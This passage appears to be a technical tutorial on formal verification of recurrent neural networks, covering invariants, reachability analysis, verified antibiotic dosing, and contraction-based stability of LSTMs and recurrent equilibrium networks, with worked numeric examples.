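The proofs also cover only small, independent changes to each number. If someone speaks slightly more slowly, or a patient eats lunch ten minutes later, a whole pattern shifts in time, which can change individual values by far more than $\varepsilon$. For text, Du and colleagues allow small changes to the list of numbers that represents a word. Replacing the word with a synonym may change those numbers much more, and the slightly altered numbers may not represent any word.

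Finally, the proofs start from a known hidden state, usually zero. This suits the helicopter estimator, which resets its memory before every window, but a glucose monitor that has been running for a week could be in many states. The same calculations work if $h_0$ can be anything within a given range, but someone then has to show that the range contains every state the monitor could have reached, and a proof over a fixed number of steps cannot do that.

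## Can a proof cover long or unending operation?

A glucose monitor that has run for a week has processed about 2,000 readings, far more than any method in the previous section can follow step by step. Some proofs instead use an invariant, a set of hidden states that the network cannot leave under the allowed inputs once it is inside. If every state in the set gives a safe output, the network stays safe for as long as it runs. Since the general problem is undecidable, no search can find such a set for every safe network, but finding one for a particular network may be easy.

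### Three checks and a worked interval

Let $F(h, x)$ be the network's update and $S$ the proposed set. The proof has to establish that

- the starting state $h_0$ is in $S$;
- $F(h, x)$ is in $S$ for every $h$ in $S$ and every allowed input $x$;
- every $h$ in $S$ gives an output that the specification allows.

The first two checks put $h_1$ in $S$, then $h_2$, and so on without end.

We can return to the one-number network $h_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$, starting at 0, with every input between −0.1 and 0.1. The specification requires the state to stay between −0.3 and 0.3. To prove that it always does, we can show that the state never leaves the smaller interval from −0.2 to 0.2. From a state in that interval, the highest possible next state is tanh(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1), or about 0.197, and by symmetry the lowest is about −0.197. The state therefore starts inside the interval and every step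 keeps it there, so the specification holds for all time.

The interval from −0.15 to 0.15 fails because a state of 0.15 and an input of 0.1 lead to a next state of 0.173, which is outside the interval. The smallest symmetric interval that works is about −0.195 to 0.195.

An invariant can also prove that a network retains an input. With a weight of 2 instead of 0.5, a single input of 1 puts the state at 0.76. The interval from 0.7 to 1 is an invariant for this network, since the lowest next state is tanh(1.4 − 0.1), about 0.86, and the highest is tanh(2.1), about 0.97. Later noise of up to 0.1 therefore cannot erase the 1, however many steps the network runs.

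The second check uses one copy of the network, however long the horizon is. For the recurrent network with 64 ReLUs from an earlier section, the verifier handles 64 ReLUs instead of the 18,432 in a day's unrolled network. Most of the difficulty is in finding $S$.

### How a search can miss a valid invariant

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) describes two searches. A growing search starts with the initial states and adds whatever the system can reach in one step, two steps and so on, until a step adds nothing new. A shrinking search starts with every conceivable state and applies the update repeatedly until all remaining states are safe. It checks the early steps separately. If neither search succeeds within a chosen number of steps, the result is "unknown".

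Here is what both searches do on the one-number network with a weight of 0.5:

| Steps | Growing from 0 | Shrinking from all states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.100 | ±0.537 |
| 2 | ±0.149 | ±0.353 |
| 3 | ±0.173 | ±0.270 |
| 4 | ±0.184 | ±0.231 |

The growing search never finishes, because each step widens the interval slightly and it approaches ±0.195 without reaching it. The shrinking search succeeds after three steps, when all remaining states are within 0.3. It also helps when a monitor's current state is unknown, because wherever this network starts, its state is within 0.27 three steps later.

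A search for an invariant can also fail because it considers only one type of shape. In the previous section's example, a hidden state of two numbers rotates by 45 degrees at each step. If a box has sides $w_1$ and $w_2$, the box needed to enclose its rotated copy has both sides equal to $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which is always more than the shorter original side. So no box is an invariant except the single point at the centre of rotation, even though every disc around that point is.

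### Turning time into an input

The first verifier to use invariants for general recurrent networks let its sets widen with time. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, look for two slopes $\alpha_l$ and $\alpha_u$ for every memory unit, such that its stored value $m_t$ satisfies

$$\alpha_l\,(t-1) \;\le\; m_t \;\le\; \alpha_u\,(t-1).$$

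The program RnnVerify turns each memory unit into an ordinary input and adds one more input for the time $t$. This gives a feedforward network only one neuron larger than the original. A standard verifier must then check whether the bounds at one step imply the bounds at the next, and whether they imply the specification at every step up to the horizon.

For example, let $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with inputs between −3 and 3, and require the state to stay below 16 for five steps. With a slope of 3, the stored value before step $t$ is at most $3(t-1)$. The new input adds at most 3, so the state after step $t$ is at most $3t$, and the bound carries over to the next step. The state is therefore at most 15 at step 5, which meets the specification. A slope of 2 is too tight, because $2(t-1) + 3$ is more than $2t$. A slope of 4 carries over but allows a state of 19 at step 5, which is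 above the limit. For a single unit, RnnVerify finds a suitable slope by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. When a layer has several memory units, each bound depends on the others, so a mixed-integer solver has to choose all the slopes together.

Bounds that widen forever usually can't prove that a property holds indefinitely, so the method still needs a fixed number of steps, but that number hardly affects the running time. On one small network, RnnVerify proved a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues had not finished after 24 hours.

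Jacoby and colleagues then tested six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons on 25 inputs each, for every horizon from 2 to 20 steps. RnnVerify reported a proof for 1,919 of the 2,850 cases, or 67%, and was inconclusive on the rest. Half the cases took less than about 5.4 seconds. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs it reported a proof for.

| Memory units | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
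|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in one layer | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 in one layer | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 in each of two layers | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 in one layer | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bounds keep widening with each step while the real stored values usually level off, so proofs are harder over longer sequences. The number of memory units mattered more than the number of steps. With eight units in one layer, the method failed on most inputs at three steps, and practical LSTMs often have 64 units or more.

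Even the 67% may be too high, because Tran and colleagues later found counterexamples to some of RnnVerify's results. Each case also tested only whether the second-placed speaker could overtake the first, and the inputs were artificial.

### A network with known phases

Knowing the task can make invariants easier to find. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) studies a network that performs a task from a psychology experiment, in which a person watches dots that move randomly but drift left or right on average, then reports the direction. The network has seven hidden units and runs for 110 steps. Its inputs are constant for the first 10 steps, so a program can calculate the resulting state in advance. The network receives noisy evidence during the next 50 steps and only a signal to answer during the last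 50.

Within each phase the limits on the inputs stay the same, so one invariant can cover the whole phase. The program starts with a polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, that contains the possible states, and applies one step of the network. If any of the resulting states fall outside the polytope, the program moves the faces outwards to enclose them and tries again. If the polytope grows into the unsafe region, the program calculates one step exactly and starts again from there.

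The main specification required the network to choose the right direction if all the evidence lies in a given range on one side of zero. Zhang and colleagues tried 30 ranges, with a limit of 100 minutes each. Plain interval bounds were enough for 19 of them.

| Method | 19 simple ranges | 8 hard ranges, positive evidence | 3 hard ranges, negative evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariants | 19 | 8 | 0 |
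| Exact star sets | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| Approximate star sets | 19 | 3 | 3 |

On the positive ranges, the number of separate polytopes grew rapidly, but the invariants made it unnecessary to follow most of them. On the negative ranges, the polytopes became too complicated, with about 100,000 faces within 15 steps, whereas star sets needed half a second. Under a second specification, which allowed one strong piece of evidence in the opposite direction, the invariant method settled 23 of 48 cases and exact star sets settled 29.

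These proofs assume that every evidence value stays within a stated range, but the evidence in training followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The widest range tested was 0.63 to 1.66, around a value of 1.02. If the evidence averages 1.02, all 50 values fall within that range in fewer than one trial in 300. A glucose monitor would add another problem, because meals and exercise do not divide the day into phases of known length.

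### When the output changes the next input

So far the inputs could be anything within their limits. But if a network controls an insulin pump, its dose affects the next glucose reading. A proof that allowed every sequence of readings would have to cover a patient whose glucose stays at 300 despite repeated large doses. Excluding such cases requires a model of how the environment responds. The state then consists of the environment's state and the network's hidden state. Much of the research on such loops assumes a controller without memory. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for instance, defines the controller as a function of the current state alone and fixes the horizon in advance.

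Reachable sets can be calculated forward or backward in time. The forward reachable set contains every state the system can reach in $t$ steps from the allowed starting states. The backward reachable set contains every starting state that leads to a given target region in $t$ steps. If the target is the unsafe region, the system is safe at step $t$ when the backward set contains no allowed starting state. If the proof fails, the backward set shows which allowed starting states lead to the unsafe region.

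Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, calculate forward and backward reachable sets for ReLU networks. They collect all pairs of an initial state and the state it leads to at step $t$. The forward set contains the step-$t$ states from pairs with an allowed initial state, and the backward set contains the initial states from pairs that end in the target region.

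They store these pairs as a hybrid zonotope, a zonotope in which some of the vectors' multipliers must be exactly −1 or 1 instead of anything in between. Linear equations can also link the multipliers. For example, the numbers $3b + a$, where $b$ is −1 or 1 and $a$ is anywhere between −1 and 1, form two separate intervals, from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4. One formula can thus describe many separate pieces, which is useful because a ReLU that can switch divides the states into two cases.

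An exact description needs one two-valued multiplier for each ReLU that can switch, and $n$ multipliers allow up to $2^n$ combinations. To limit the computation, the user sets a maximum number of multipliers. The program encloses any ReLUs beyond that limit in triangles, as the approximate star method does. It keeps exact the ReLUs whose triangles would have the largest area, which is $-\alpha\beta/2$ for an input range from $\alpha < 0$ to $\beta > 0$. For example, a ReLU with a range from −1 to 1 (area 0.5) has priority over one with a range from −0.1 to 2 (area 0.1). Raising the maximum never makes the calculated set larger, and with enough multipliers the set is exact.

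The main example is a pair of carts connected by springs and dampers. A recurrent network with four memory units models the carts, and another with eight controls them. Zhang and Xu calculated the forward sets up to step 5, with 0.1 seconds between steps. The number of ReLUs that could switch rose from 3 at step 2 to 9 at step 5, so nine two-valued multipliers gave the exact sets. Limiting the number to two gave visibly larger sets. They also calculated backward from a small unsafe region to find the starting states that lead to it. They report no run times, so it is hard to judge how much computation the larger sets save. Their method does not unroll the network, but the description still grows because each step adds ReLUs that can switch.

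"Exact" here refers to the two networks. The network that represents the carts is an approximation trained on simulated data, and the sets do not allow for its errors. That network also responds to the same force in the same way every time. Marzari and Marchesini criticise an earlier backward method for assuming a fully known environment without randomness. They consider such environments rare in complex tasks, and their objection also applies to the carts.

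### Recurrent controllers without a time limit

A proof can cover unlimited operation if it finds an invariant, here a set of states that the controller and its environment never leave once they start in it. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) gave the first sound algorithm of this type for recurrent ReLU controllers. Let $C$ be the set of safe environment states. The algorithm collects every action that the controller could take after any history of observations from $C$, then checks whether any of these actions could move the environment out of $C$ in one step. If none can, a system that starts in $C$ never leaves it.

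This check is sound but pessimistic, because it combines every safe state with every possible action. If an insulin controller gives a large dose at a glucose level of 250, the check also pairs that dose with a level of 80, where it would be dangerous. The proof then fails even if the controller would never give that dose at 80. The three-page paper reports no experiments.

The later method of Hosseini and colleagues avoids this by searching for sets of combined states that pair each environment state only with the hidden states that can occur with it. They report the first proofs without a time limit for such systems, in simulated environments from two standard reinforcement-learning libraries.

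Their method also handles claims that something must eventually happen, such as a high glucose level dropping back. No finite run can disprove such a claim by itself. But if the level stays high until the environment and the hidden state both return to earlier values, the same events can repeat forever, which is a counterexample.

Both methods let the environment respond in several ways to the same action, so a model can include patients who react differently to the same dose. However, the environment and the controller must be piecewise linear or be approximated that way. Hosseini and colleagues regard this restriction as minor, and it is for a ReLU network, which is already piecewise linear. An LSTM has to be approximated because it multiplies gates by stored values, and a proof about the approximation applies to the LSTM itself only if the sets also include the approximation error.

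*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) extends a different kind of unlimited-time proof to loops with recurrent controllers. This kind of proof depends on finding a quantity, calculated from the combined state, that keeps falling as the system settles.

### An antibiotic controller that never exceeds the limit

With a good model of the environment, a property of a single decision can be enough for a guarantee over unending operation. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Every 12 hours, the network chooses a dose from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It is a feedforward network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, so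 it has no memory of its own, and earlier doses matter only through the drug still in the blood.

The patient model treats the body as one well-mixed volume. A dose $D$ raises the concentration after time $t$ by

$$C(D, t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right),$$

where $k_a$ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, $k_e$ the rate at which it eliminates it, and $V_d$ the volume. The rise peaks at $t = \ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a - k_e)$ and then fades. Its height is proportional to the dose, so we can write the peak as $gD$, with a constant $g$ for each patient.

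Let $f(c)$ be the dose that the network gives at concentration $c$. The property to prove is

$$c + g\,f(c) \le C_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } C_{\text{safe}}.$$

The new dose must keep the drug level within the limit even if none of the old drug disappears. If the limit is 40 units and each gram adds 20 at its peak, a patient at 25 units may receive at most 0.75 grams. The exponentials are constants here, so the condition is linear in the network's input and output, and an ordinary verifier can check it.

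The rest follows by induction. Suppose the concentration is within the limit when a dose is due. If doses are far enough apart, all earlier ones have passed their peaks and their contributions can only fall. The new dose adds at most the difference between the current concentration and the limit, so the limit holds until the next dose, when the same argument applies. Sirman and colleagues checked this part in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The Rocq proof assumes the verifier's result about the network, so an error in the verifier could still invalidate the whole proof.

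The guarantee assumes that the patient model's constants, $k_a$, $k_e$ and $V_d$, are known and do not change, and that the network receives the true concentration. If the patient's kidneys get worse, the drug stays in the body longer and each dose peaks higher, so a proof for the old constants no longer applies. The published formula for the total concentration also counts only the controller's doses and leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start. The same argument could include that drug, since its concentration only falls. A network that never gave any antibiotic would also satisfy the property, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well theirs treats patients.

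A recurrent controller could use the same patient model, but its dose would depend on its hidden state as well as the concentration. The one-step property would then have to hold for every hidden state in an invariant. An LSTM already has one, because each entry of its hidden state always lies between −1 and 1. But near the concentration limit, the dose must be almost zero for every hidden state in that range, including states the LSTM would never reach at such a concentration. A trained LSTM would probably fail this check, so a proof would need a smaller invariant that links the hidden state to the concentration.

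## Can a recurrent network be built to be stable?

The methods in the previous two sections analyse a network after training, when it may already be too complicated for a proof. Engineers can also restrict the weights during training so that every network training can produce has a known property. They usually choose stability, which means roughly that old errors fade instead of growing. A stable network has error bounds that hold however long it runs, but it cannot retain information indefinitely. Researchers disagree about how much this reduces accuracy.

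### Fixed points, cycles and chaos

A recurrent network is a dynamical system, meaning a state together with a rule for calculating the next state. The one-number network $h_t = \tanh(w\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ shows the main types of behaviour when all its inputs are zero. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. With $w = 0.5$ the only fixed point is 0, and every starting state moves towards it. With $w = 2$ the fixed points are 0 and the attractors 0.96 and −0.96, which let the network store a bit. With $w = -2$ the state ends up in a cycle, alternating between 0.96 and −0.96.

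A chaotic network never settles into a fixed point or a cycle. Its state stays within bounds, but tiny differences between states grow exponentially. Two ReLUs are enough to produce this behaviour:

$$z_t = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{t-1}) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{t-1} - 0.5).$$

The rule doubles $z$ when it is below 0.5 and replaces it with $2(1 - z)$ otherwise. If $z$ starts between 0 and 1, it stays there. Both cases double the difference between two nearby states, so a difference of one millionth grows to the size of the whole range in about 20 steps.

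The largest Lyapunov exponent measures this growth. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, define it as

$$\lambda_{\max} = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \ln \big\| J_T\,J_{T-1} \cdots J_2 \big\|,$$

where the $J_t$ are the same Jacobians that make gradients vanish or explode in training. A negative exponent means that nearby states draw together. Chaos requires a positive one, and in the example it is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

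### An error bound without a time limit

Contraction rules out chaos by requiring that two runs on the same inputs always draw together. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a network with the update $F$ stable if there is a rate $\alpha < 1$ such that

$$\|F(h, x) - F(h', x)\| \le \alpha\,\|h - h'\|$$

for all states $h$ and $h'$ and every input $x$. The one-number network with $w = 0.5$ meets this condition with $\alpha = 0.5$, because tanh never enlarges a difference.

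Suppose that we run this network twice, and that each input in the second run differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the two states after step $t$. The update halves the old distance, or shrinks it further, and the new input adds at most $\varepsilon$:

$$d_t \le 0.5\,d_{t-1} + \varepsilon.$$

Applying this inequality repeatedly gives

$$d_t \le 0.5^t d_0 + \varepsilon\,(1 + 0.5 + \dots + 0.5^{t-1}) \le 0.5^t d_0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - 0.5} = 0.5^t d_0 + 2\varepsilon.$$

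If both runs start from the same state, $d_0$ is zero and the states are never more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. In the first section, a calculation for three particular inputs with errors of up to 0.1 gave a maximum change of 0.16. For errors of the same size, the new bound is 0.2, slightly looser, but it holds for every input sequence of any length.

The argument fails once the weight reaches 1. The sum grows to $t\varepsilon$ when $w = 1$ and to $(2^t - 1)\varepsilon$ when $w = 2$. The network's real behaviour also gets worse. With $w = 1$ and inputs of zero, a constant error of 0.001 eventually moves the state to about 0.14, which is 140 times the error. A constant error of one millionth eventually moves the state by about 14,000 times the error, so no fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$ can serve as a bound.

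The same derivation works for a vector of tanh or ReLU units. If the norm $\|W_h\|$ is below 1, the states of two runs from the same start never differ by more than $\|W_x\|\,\varepsilon/(1 - \|W_h\|)$.

Contraction is defined for runs that receive the same inputs, so it doesn't automatically cover a forecaster that uses its own predictions as inputs. If we feed the state of the $w = 0.5$ network back as its next input, the update becomes $\tanh(1.5\,h_{t-1})$, which is no longer a contraction and has two stable fixed points, near 0.86 and −0.86.

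### Input-to-state stability

Control engineers often use a more general condition called input-to-state stability. It requires that

$$\|h_t\| \le \beta(\|h_0\|, t) + \gamma\Big(\max_{k \le t} \|x_k\|\Big),$$

where $\beta$ falls to zero as $t$ grows, and $\gamma$ is zero for zero inputs and increases with their size. In plain terms, the effect of the starting state dies out, and after that, small inputs can only produce small states. For the network with $w = 0.5$, we can use $\beta(s, t) = 0.5^t s$ and $\gamma(s) = 2s$. The network with $w = 2$ fails the condition, even though its state never exceeds 1, because it can stay at 0.96 for ever without any input.

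This condition limits the size of the state but says little about how far apart two runs can be. Incremental input-to-state stability limits the distance between them:

$$\|h_t - h'_t\| \le \beta(\|h_0 - h'_0\|, t) + \gamma\Big(\max_{k \le t} \|x_k - x'_k\|\Big).$$

The $2\varepsilon$ bound is an example. The incremental version is more useful for proving robustness to sensor errors.

### Conditions on the weights of an LSTM

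An LSTM needs its own analysis because its gates multiply the cell state. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, derived a condition that a program can check from the weights alone. Suppose that all inputs lie between −1 and 1. The forget gate can then never exceed

$$\bar f = s\big(\big\|\,[\,W_f \;\; R_f \;\; b_f\,]\,\big\|_\infty\big),$$

where $s$ is the sigmoid and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The limits $\bar i$ and $\bar o$ for the input and output gates have the same form. The LSTM is input-to-state stable if

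$$(1 + \bar o)\,\bar f < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad (1 + \bar o)\,\bar i\,\|R_c\|_1 < 1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the largest column sum. This is a severe restriction. The limit $\bar o$ is at least 0.5, so the first inequality keeps the forget gate below 2/3. Along the direct path, less than 2% of a stored value would remain after ten steps.

Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, found a less restrictive condition:

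$$\bar f + \bar o\,\bar i\,\|R_c\| < 1.$$

Here the forget gate can approach 1 if the candidate depends little enough on the previous hidden state. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes this condition further by assuming that the network starts in a smaller invariant set. All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an LSTM that fails them may still be stable.

For the incremental version, Terzi and colleagues track the difference in the cell state and the difference in the hidden state between two runs. A 2 × 2 matrix limits how these differences carry over to the next step. For the LSTM they trained, the matrix was

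$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.819 & 0.215 \\ 0.502 & 0.135 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The entry 0.819 is the largest possible value of the forget gate, and 0.215 limits how much a difference in the hidden state can change the cell state. The largest eigenvalue is 0.95, so in the long run a difference in starting states shrinks by at least 5% per step. Errors that shift the cell state by up to $\delta$ at every step can move it by at most about $20\delta$ in total, by the same geometric series as before. This network would fail the condition of Bonassi and colleagues, since $(1 + 0.61) \times 0.82$ is about 1.32. The recurrent matrices of its three gates had norms of only 0.01, so the gates responded almost entirely to the current input.

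### Training a stable LSTM

Ordinary gradient descent can move the weights outside the stable region. Bonassi and colleagues used an optimiser that accepts the stability inequalities as constraints. Terzi and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for violating them and a much smaller reward for satisfying them with a safety margin. A penalty doesn't guarantee stability, so someone has to check the final weights. De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks*, check the stability condition during training and save only weights that satisfy it.

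The first two papers tested their networks on a simulated chemical reactor, in which the flow of an alkaline liquid controls the acidity. Terzi and colleagues measured accuracy as

$$\text{FIT} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\|y - \hat y\|}{\|y - \bar y\|}\right),$$

where $y$ is the measured output, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average output. Their LSTM had seven units and scored 96.5%. The five-unit LSTM of Bonassi and colleagues scored 98%, but they divided by the size of the output instead of its variation, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

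In *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks*, Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues (2023) later extended the incremental condition to several layers and modelled a real electronically controlled car brake. They recorded six three-minute experiments at 200 measurements per second. An LSTM with two layers of eight units scored 88.6%, while a linear model sometimes predicted impossible negative pressures.

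These results show that small stable LSTMs can model such machines well, but not whether an unrestricted LSTM would have done better. De Carli and colleagues made that comparison on an industrial oven that shrinks plastic film around bottles. Their stable LSTM was more accurate than LSTMs and GRUs trained without the stability penalty, and also beat a physics-based model. An oven suits a stable model because its temperature naturally settles when the heating stays constant.

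### Networks that contract for every choice of weights

The requirement that $\|W_h\|$ be below 1 also excludes some contracting networks. Consider

$$p_t = \tanh(0.5\,p_{t-1} + q_{t-1}), \qquad q_t = \tanh(0.5\,q_{t-1} + x_t).$$

If two runs differ by 0.1 in $q$ and agree in $p$, one step can increase the ordinary distance between them to 0.112. But suppose that we measure the distance as $|\Delta p| + 4|\Delta q|$, where $\Delta$ means the difference between the runs. After one step it is at most

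$$0.5|\Delta p| + |\Delta q| + 4 \times 0.5|\Delta q| = 0.5|\Delta p| + 3|\Delta q| \le 0.75\,\big(|\Delta p| + 4|\Delta q|\big).$$

By this measure, the distance shrinks by at least a quarter at every step. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, therefore allow a constant factor $K$ in their definition of contraction, so that the distance after $t$ steps is at most $K\alpha^t$ times the original. Their recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, has the form

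$$v_t = \sigma(C h_{t-1} + D v_t + E x_t + b_v), \qquad h_t = A h_{t-1} + B v_t + G x_t + b_h.$$

The vector $v_t$ appears on both sides of the first equation, so the program has to solve for it. In a simpler version, each entry of $v_t$ depends only on earlier entries, so the program can calculate them in order. Revay and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the two versions.

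To prove contraction, they measure the distance between two runs by $\Delta h^\top P\,\Delta h$, where the matrix $P$ plays a similar role to the factor 4 in the example. The distance shrinks if a matrix $H$, built from $P$ and the weights, is positive definite, meaning that $u^\top H u > 0$ for every nonzero vector $u$. Checking this condition throughout training is often intractable for large RENs, according to *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025).

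Revay and colleagues avoid the check by constructing the matrix first. For any matrix $X$ and small positive number $\delta$, the matrix

$$H = X^\top X + \delta I$$

is positive definite, because $u^\top H u = \|Xu\|^2 + \delta\|u\|^2$. The program trains $X$ without any restrictions and calculates the network's weights from the blocks of $H$. We could do the same for the one-number network by training a number $\theta$ and setting $w = \theta/\sqrt{1 + \theta^2}$, which always lies between −1 and 1. The tutorial *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the contraction condition also guarantees that the equation for $v_t$ has a unique solution.

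An extended construction lets the designer limit the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a difference between inputs. Differences are measured by the square root of the sum of squares over the whole sequence. Revay and colleagues tested such limits on vibration data from an F-16 fighter jet. "Largest found" is the greatest magnification a gradient search could produce.

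| Guaranteed limit | Largest found | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| contraction only | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The tightest limit almost doubled the error. With loose limits, the RENs were slightly more accurate than an LSTM with a similar number of parameters. A plain recurrent network magnified small adversarial disturbances by a factor of 980, and the LSTM magnified them by a factor of 290.

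*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses RENs for flight control, where a Lipschitz bound helps keep the aircraft stable when its dynamics differ from the model. RENs don't provide a way to certify an existing LSTM, though, because they lack the gates that multiply an LSTM's state.

### Bounding the sensitivity of a trained network

Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for feedforward networks, so practical methods look for an upper bound. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, unroll a plain tanh network and replace each activation function with a limit on its slope. The slope of tanh is between 0 and 1, so if its input changes by $\Delta a$, its output changes by some $\Delta h$ with

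$$\Delta h\,(\Delta a - \Delta h) \ge 0.$$

One step of the one-number network shows how this gives a bound. Here $\Delta a = 0.5\,\Delta h_0 + \Delta x_1$. Adding twice the inequality to $\Delta h_1^2$ gives

$$\Delta h_1^2 \le \Delta h_1^2 + 2\Delta h_1(\Delta a - \Delta h_1) = \Delta a^2 - (\Delta a - \Delta h_1)^2 \le \Delta a^2 \le 1.25\,(\Delta h_0^2 + \Delta x_1^2).$$

The Lipschitz constant for one step is therefore at most $\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 1.12. In a larger network, each unit has its own inequality at each step, and each inequality needs its own multiplier. Finding the best multipliers is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no eigenvalues of the wrong sign. Any feasible solution gives a valid bound.

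Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested 100 networks that predict water levels in three simulated connected tanks, over sequences of 1 to 100 steps. For a single step, the bound was less than 1% above the largest sensitivity that a gradient search found. For long sequences, the gap was about 30%. Ten million random tests produced much lower sensitivities than the gradient search, especially on long sequences. Restricting the inputs to the range from −1 to 1 tightened the bound by only 1.1% on average.

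The method also covers errors in the starting state, which matter when a controller restarts its model often. But the matrix grows with the horizon, and for a network with 64 units and two inputs, it would need 19,072 rows to cover a day of 288 readings. Hamelbeck and Schiffer also kept $\|W_h\|$ below 1 during training, because the sensitivity of an unstable network can grow without limit as the sequence gets longer.

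A Lipschitz constant for whole sequences can be misleading if every reading has an error. If 100 readings are each off by 5, the combined difference is $5\sqrt{100} = 50$, and the bound on the change in the output is the Lipschitz constant times 50.

### Forgetting and noise

A contracting network cannot hold a bit indefinitely. Suppose that one copy receives a 1 and another a 0, and that both then receive the same inputs. Their states draw together until noise hides the remaining difference. A rate $\alpha$ closer to 1 allows a longer memory, but it also weakens the error bound $\varepsilon/(1 - \alpha)$:

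| Rate $\alpha$ | Steps until less than 1% of a difference must remain | Bound on the effect of input errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | $2\varepsilon$ |
| 0.9 | 44 | $10\varepsilon$ |
| 0.99 | 459 | $100\varepsilon$ |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | $1{,}000\varepsilon$ |

Forgetting has advantages too. A glucose monitor that restarts with the wrong hidden state will recover by itself if its network is contracting. Forgetting can also extend a proof over a fixed number of steps to unlimited time. Miller and Hardt proved that a contracting network gives almost the same result if it starts from zero and reads only the last $k$ inputs. If each input has a size of at most $B$ and the update magnifies input differences by at most $L_x$, the two states differ by at most $\eta$ when

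$$k \ge \log_{1/\alpha}\left(\frac{L_x B}{(1 - \alpha)\,\eta}\right).$$

For the $w = 0.5$ network with inputs of at most 1, eight steps are enough for a precision of 0.01. A verifier could check all allowed sequences of eight inputs with a margin of 0.01, and check the first few outputs separately. The result would then hold for sequences of any length. At a rate of 0.99, the same precision needs 917 steps, far more than most of the verifiers described earlier can handle.

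### Do practical tasks need an unstable network?

Miller and Hardt argue that making a recurrent network stable often hurts its performance only slightly. They trained unrestricted networks on four tasks, then retrained them, imposing a stability condition after every update. Lower scores are better on every task except the airline queries.

| Task | Plain, unrestricted | Plain, stable | LSTM, unrestricted | LSTM, stable |
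|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in airline queries | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting the next word | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting the next character | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Enforcing stability made little difference to the plain networks, but it made the LSTMs clearly worse at predicting text. Part of this decline may come from how strict the stability condition is. If the forget gate can reach 0.9, for example, the absolute values of the recurrent weights into each candidate must sum to at most 0.025. The training settings may also have contributed, because Miller and Hardt kept the ones that suited the unrestricted networks.

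They think the gap is largely illusory, because the unrestricted LSTMs behaved like stable ones on real text. When they searched for pairs of states that would stay apart, the differences still shrank over about 80 to 100 steps. Cutting off the distant past also did little harm. This is good evidence that these language models didn't use a very long memory, but it doesn't certify that they are stable, because the search used only real text.

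The choice of tasks also favours their argument. Chorales and airline queries are short, whereas the LSTMs of 1997 had to retain a symbol for 1,000 steps. For 1% of a difference to remain after 1,000 steps, the contraction rate must be at least 0.995, which makes the error bound more than 200 times $\varepsilon$. Miller and Hardt conclude that if a stable network matches an unstable one, either the task doesn't need long memory or the unstable network doesn't have it.

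### Chaotic data

A contracting network that runs without new measurements cannot reproduce a chaotic process, because its largest Lyapunov exponent is always negative and chaos requires a positive one. Mikhaeil and colleagues argue that chaos is common in weather, ecosystems, the brain and the economy. They also proved that the gradients of a chaotic recurrent network, whether plain, LSTM or GRU, inevitably explode over long sequences.

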